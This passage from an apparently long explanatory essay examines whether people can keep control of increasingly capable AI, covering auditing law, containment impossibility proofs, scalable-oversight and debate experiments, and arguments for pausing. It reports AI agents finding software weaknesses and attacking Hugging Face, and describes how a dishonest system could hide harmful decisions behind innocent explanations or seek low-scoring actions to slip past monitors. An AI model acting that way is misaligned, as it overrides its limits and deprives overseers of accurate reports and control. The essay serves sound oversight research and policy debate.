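If the law required companies to host embedded evaluators, those evaluators would have the access that is METR's greatest advantage, without needing the company's permission. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also argue that auditors should have secure access to information that companies do not publish. They propose several levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception, so that people reading an audit know how much it could have found.

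An evaluator who spends months alongside a company's researchers may find it harder to deliver a damaging report. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The trial suggests that better incentives can overcome much of this problem, but its auditors visited each plant for only about three days a year. Gujarat's rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a law on embedded evaluators could set a similar limit.

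The evidence favours embedded evaluators whom a public body appoints and pays from a compulsory levy on the companies, with a second organisation repeating some of their work. This would be expensive and would still need a regulator willing to act. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology has argued that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", Broadband Breakfast reports. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution under a state regulator that could close them if accurate readings showed they were polluting too much.

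The law would also have to specify what the evaluators examine. Bogen and her colleagues point out that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that a law aimed at a few companies and severe dangers is easier to enforce. Falco and colleagues' industry boards could cover hiring tools and medical devices separately. Even a law limited to catastrophic risks could repeat New York City's mistake if it left out unreleased models or let companies decide which systems it covered.

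## Can control last when AI outperforms its overseers?

Even auditors with full legal powers must be able to recognise a dangerous system, and AI now outperforms people at a growing number of tasks. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65% correctly. GPT-4 scored 39% in late 2023, and the leading model of 2026 scores about 94%, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026). The Forum warns that better AI can weaken oversight, because reviewers who do less of the work know less about it and catch fewer mistakes.

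An overseer can sometimes check the work of a more capable system. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can quickly check that 89 × 97 is right. Looking for sabotage in a long program is harder, because the author may have hidden it. How long control can last depends partly on how much of AI's work is as easy to check as the multiplication.

### A proof that containment is impossible

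Some researchers think it is mathematically impossible to guarantee lasting control of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than the best human minds. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no program can reliably predict whether such a system will harm people.

Their proof relies on the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine which will happen for every program and input. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs for ever if the result is that it will finish and stops otherwise, so the checker would be wrong in both cases.

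Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to harm:

1. Suppose a checker can always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if T finishes, since otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. The harm checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes.
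5. No checker can do that for every T, so the harm checker can't exist.

This covers all possible programs, whereas an AI system is one particular program. To apply it to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on data as complex as the state of the world. Engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But the researchers think such restrictions would make an AI system useless for problems like epidemics and climate change.

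*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), disputes that assumption. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers need to verify only the program they choose to build, and they can choose one that is easy to verify. They could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose what to work out for reasons that others can often understand.

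The reply defeats the claim that safe AI is mathematically impossible, although coding agents have since weakened one part of the reply. These agents routinely write and run new programs, so developers can't assume that an AI won't run arbitrary code. But people can limit what a program does without predicting it, as with the gate on the water tank. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if the controls block it when it would do harm and allow it otherwise. Their proof doesn't rule out a gate that blocks every action it can't verify as safe, including some harmless ones.

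They also concede that approximate checkers could work with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". CSER accepts that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice. The remaining practical questions are how small the error rate can be and how much useful work the controls would block.

### Perfect control and good odds

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of results of this kind. The broadest, from Yampolskiy's earlier work, is that humanity cannot both benefit from a superior intelligence and remain safely in control of it. The proof uses self-defeating commands. If someone orders a machine to disobey, it can't comply, because obeying would mean disobeying.

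According to the survey itself, this argument proves little, because it applies equally to people and even to self-control. The argument also covers only "explicit" control, in which a machine takes orders literally. It leaves open whether people could control a machine that uses common sense or works out what they intended. Alfonseca made a similar comparison with people in an interview with Yuan (2021), asking whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances.

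Another result in the survey is more worrying for overseers, though Brcic and Yampolskiy only sketch a proof. Any explanation simpler than the full computation leaves something out, so several explanations can fit the same decision. A dishonest system that understands its checker could therefore choose a harmful decision that has an innocent explanation. Brcic and Yampolskiy suggest that the simpler the explanation is compared with the real process, the more harmful decisions the system can justify. A widening gap in ability between the system and its overseers would then be dangerous even if every explanation sounded reasonable.

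They conclude that nobody can guarantee safety with certainty, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers formal guarantees for AI agents using conformal techniques, which set a threshold from past cases. Suppose a monitor has scored 99 actions known to be harmful, and its developer sets the alarm to go off for any score at or above the fifth-lowest. If the next harmful action comes from the same source as the others, it has at most a 5% chance of scoring too low to set off the alarm. The 5% limit no longer holds if the agent looks for low-scoring actions, because its actions then don't come from the same source.

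### A contest between unequal players

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of success falls as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to escape oversight. They gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. If the Houdini's rating in the game is g points higher than the Guard's, the Guard wins with probability

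1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

Equal players each win half the time. A Guard 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, one 400 behind wins 9%, and one 800 behind wins 1%.

A model's rating in one of these games need not rise in step with its general ability, which the researchers took from a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two replies. They fitted lines relating the two in four games, and used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability:

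| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify a hidden enemy through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

At this gap, the arguments in Debate gave the judge almost no help. Debate's result looks much the best, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. More encouragingly, on the main set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, general capability helped the attacker more than the defender, but more capable models mainly wrote more backdoors that worked and were no better at disguising them.

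These estimates assume that overseers can work in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final system is 800 points stronger than the first trusted model, and the game gives a Guard a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability (these numbers are invented):

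| Stages | Guard's position at each stage | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points behind | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | Level | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points ahead | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 points ahead | 85% | 27% |

Smaller stages are easier to oversee, but with too many of them, at least one is likely to fail. Without the 400-point advantage, a single stage would succeed 1% of the time, and two stages would succeed even less often. Oversight in stages therefore works best on tasks where checking is easier than deceiving.

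The percentages are rough, partly because the researchers told models to misbehave rather than studying models that had learned to, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The researchers also extrapolated from fitted lines to get these estimates. In the Backdoor Code games they ran, even the strongest attackers did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest Guards. The study is more useful for showing which conditions favour an overseer than for predicting how often real oversight will fail.

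### Debate with newer models

Debate has done better in later experiments, under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In one pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The judge scored 14 points higher when given the critic's response as well as the solver's defence of its answer than when given the defence alone. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

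Debate helped in the three most capable of the five pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to accept the critic's opinion without checking it. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first critique. The pattern is promising but needs more testing, since there were only five pairings. The tasks also had answers a computer could check, unlike much of an agent's work.

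In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people as well. They chose unfamiliar scientific topics, arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single adviser arguing for one answer didn't help. Debate therefore helped people judge the arguments of a much better-informed model, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

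Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve the results. When similar judges discussed a case, those who were right but outnumbered changed their answers more often than those who were wrong but outnumbered. The reverse happened when the judges were diverse.

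Other methods might do better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a more cooperative way of settling disagreements between expert models beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is too early to rank such methods for agents in real use. Checking a system's work step by step, for example, has worked well in mathematics, but the steps in open-ended tasks often have no verifiable answer.

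Oversight that works on today's systems may also become less effective. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalysed an earlier oversight experiment and found that the human judges probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production, so nobody knows how well they would work under the volume and pressure of real use.

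### Why more reviewers may not help

The volume of agents' logs is a problem even when each task is simple. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If a company's agents did 1,000 such tasks a day, reading every log would take about 63 people eight hours a day.

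Reading only the answers would be much quicker, but it can miss the failure. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the result passed the test, and even ten reviewers who saw only the answer would have approved it. The researchers found the mistake only when they looked at how the agent had worked.

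Passi and Singh want developers to let reviewers click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and employers to give reviewers the time, expertise and authority to act. They conclude that asking users to "oversee more" isn't enough, and warn that more reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent when failures are rare. They studied particular cases closely and didn't measure what extra reviewers would achieve. *Comprehension Audits* found no research on scaling human oversight to very large volumes of AI output.

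Passi and Singh expect agents to keep failing, as other technologies do. Unlike those who argue that control is impossible, they think organisations can manage these failures if they plan for them. They doubt only that one person with a pause button can manage them.

### Is AI a normal technology?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, makes the best-known case that familiar methods will be enough to control AI. They describe AI as transformative but comparable to earlier technologies, and reject the idea that it is an approaching superintelligence. They argue that human power comes more from tools and institutions than from raw intelligence, so a very capable system need not be a very powerful one. They think people can keep control through auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a system, formal verification,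 and giving each system only the access it needs, according to a summary of the essay. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, according to a critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*.

Their argument also depends on change being slow. Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades, because businesses and public services adopt new methods slowly. One of his slides on catastrophic risks reads, "We have work to do but we're on track."

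The distinction between capability and power still matters in late 2026. A model that scores 94% on science questions can't move money unless someone gives it access or it gets in through a software weakness. But OpenAI's agents found such weaknesses themselves before they attacked Hugging Face.

The expectation of slow change looks weaker for AI companies themselves. A developer can use a new model immediately, before any customer or regulator has seen it, while a hospital may take years to adopt it. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up the development of new models. Slow adoption elsewhere gives society time to prepare for lost jobs or faulty medical tools, but it gives much less protection against an unreleased model that escapes its developer's controls.

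OpenAI could probably have caught the attack on Hugging Face early with ordinary engineering, but only if it had switched on its existing monitor. Aviation shows that institutions learn from accidents, but it had decades to do so, and each crash destroyed one aircraft. Kapoor and Narayanan's approach works only if AI's failures stay small enough to learn from.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that treating AI as an uncontrollable superintelligence has dangers of its own. Drastic interventions, they write, would make things "much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Restricting advanced AI to a few organisations, for example, would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from whatever goes wrong. This is good advice for most harms, but resilience can't help with a failure too severe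 to recover from.

### Leaving some systems unbuilt

If overseers might lose control of a system, its developers could decide not to build it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people rise as users hand over more control. Hugging Face researchers published it more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked the company. The paper ranks systems by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model only processes text. At higher levels, it chooses which tools to use and when to continue, and at the highest, it writes and runs new code without human limits.

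One of the paper's examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Staff checked the warning against other systems and found it was wrong. A fully autonomous system might have responded before anyone checked. The example supports having separate sources of information as much as having a human decide, since people looking only at the faulty computer would have had only its false report to go on.

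The proposal would still allow agents that work within limits and leave people able to intervene. It would therefore give up much less than a ban on agents, but developers would have to agree on where full autonomy begins. Many coding agents already write and run programs, usually within some restrictions. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) sets a higher threshold, systems that can develop their own objectives. A company could satisfy a rule based on that threshold with an agent that breaks into other companies' computers to pursue the goal it was given.

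Requiring human approval may also achieve little if people approve dangerous requests, as most of Anthropic's testers did. Rules against full autonomy would need to require tests of whether people can stop an agent in practice. Otherwise, companies could comply by hiring someone to approve requests without checking them.

### Buying time

Others would slow the development of more capable systems until oversight catches up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a July 2026 statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of leading AI companies. They warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. Amodei's plan for a wait between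 model generations is one form of pacing. Imagining the Digital Future's essay *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* (2026) goes further and calls for international restrictions on AI that can outthink people, until methods for aligning it catch up.

Engels and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate what a delay could achieve. It assumes that each new generation of AI brings the same probability p of a permanent loss of control, so the chance of still being in control after n generations is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, this chance falls to half after about 13.5 generations. That takes nearly seven years if a new generation arrives every six months, but a little over two years if one arrives every two months.

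Slowing down spreads the 13.5 generations over more time but doesn't increase their number. The benefit lasts only if people use the extra time to lower p. Halving it to 2.5% would double the number of generations to about 27. It's uncertain whether they could do this during a pause, because some problems appear only in more capable models, and researchers may need those models to study them. But fixing much of what went wrong in 2026 required no new science. For example, OpenAI could have used the time to switch on its monitors and separate its network barriers.

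Keeping AI under control also has drawbacks. Alfonseca and colleagues worry that strict isolation would mean giving up AI's enormous potential benefits. People could die if a new medicine is delayed by a year. Even without a pause, oversight takes money and time, and agents lose much of their value if people have to review every step.

The hardest objection to pacing is competition. A company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a reason to make the rules apply to everyone, but countries have no common regulator. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Supporters of pacing can answer that winning the race does little good if the winner can't control the result, and that countries have agreed to limit dangerous weapons before. But such an agreement would need ways to detect secret training,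 and a country that doubted they worked would have good reason to keep going.

### Facts, definitions and acceptable risk

Some of these disagreements are factual, and research could help settle them. People who expect control to last think that overseers, helped by AI, can improve about as fast as the systems they watch, while pessimists expect the gap to widen. Experiments with debate have tested this mostly on questions with known answers, so both sides would learn more from trials on long, realistic tasks. For now, informed people disagree widely. Engels and colleagues contrast Yann LeCun, who has put the risk of losing control of superintelligent AI close to zero, with Amodei, who estimated it at 10–20% in 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton, who considers loss of control the likely outcome.

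Other disputes arise because people mean different things by control. Alfonseca and colleagues want a checker that is right about every program. Kapoor and Narayanan would count a circuit breaker that usually works as control, and Mitchell and colleagues care about how many decisions people hand over. All of them could be right about the same system, since an agent might be impossible to predict perfectly, easy to shut down, and free to make hundreds of decisions on its own. In *No, we're not getting meaningful oversight of AI*, Manheim hopes that clearer standards will make it harder for companies to claim oversight that isn't happening or may not be possible.

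People who agree on the facts and the terms could still disagree about how much risk to accept. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave that question open, and AI has no settled standard like the American goal for nuclear reactors, which is less than one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation. Suppose a year's delay loses one unit of benefit. Someone who thinks a permanent loss of control would be 1,000 times as bad would accept the delay if it lowered the chance of that loss by more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who thinks it would be only 100 times as bad would want a reduction of more than 1 percentage point. If both expected a reduction of half a point, only the first would wait.

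The people who decide may also gain more than those who bear the risk. A company's shareholders receive much of the profit from moving quickly, while a loss of control could harm people who never used its products.
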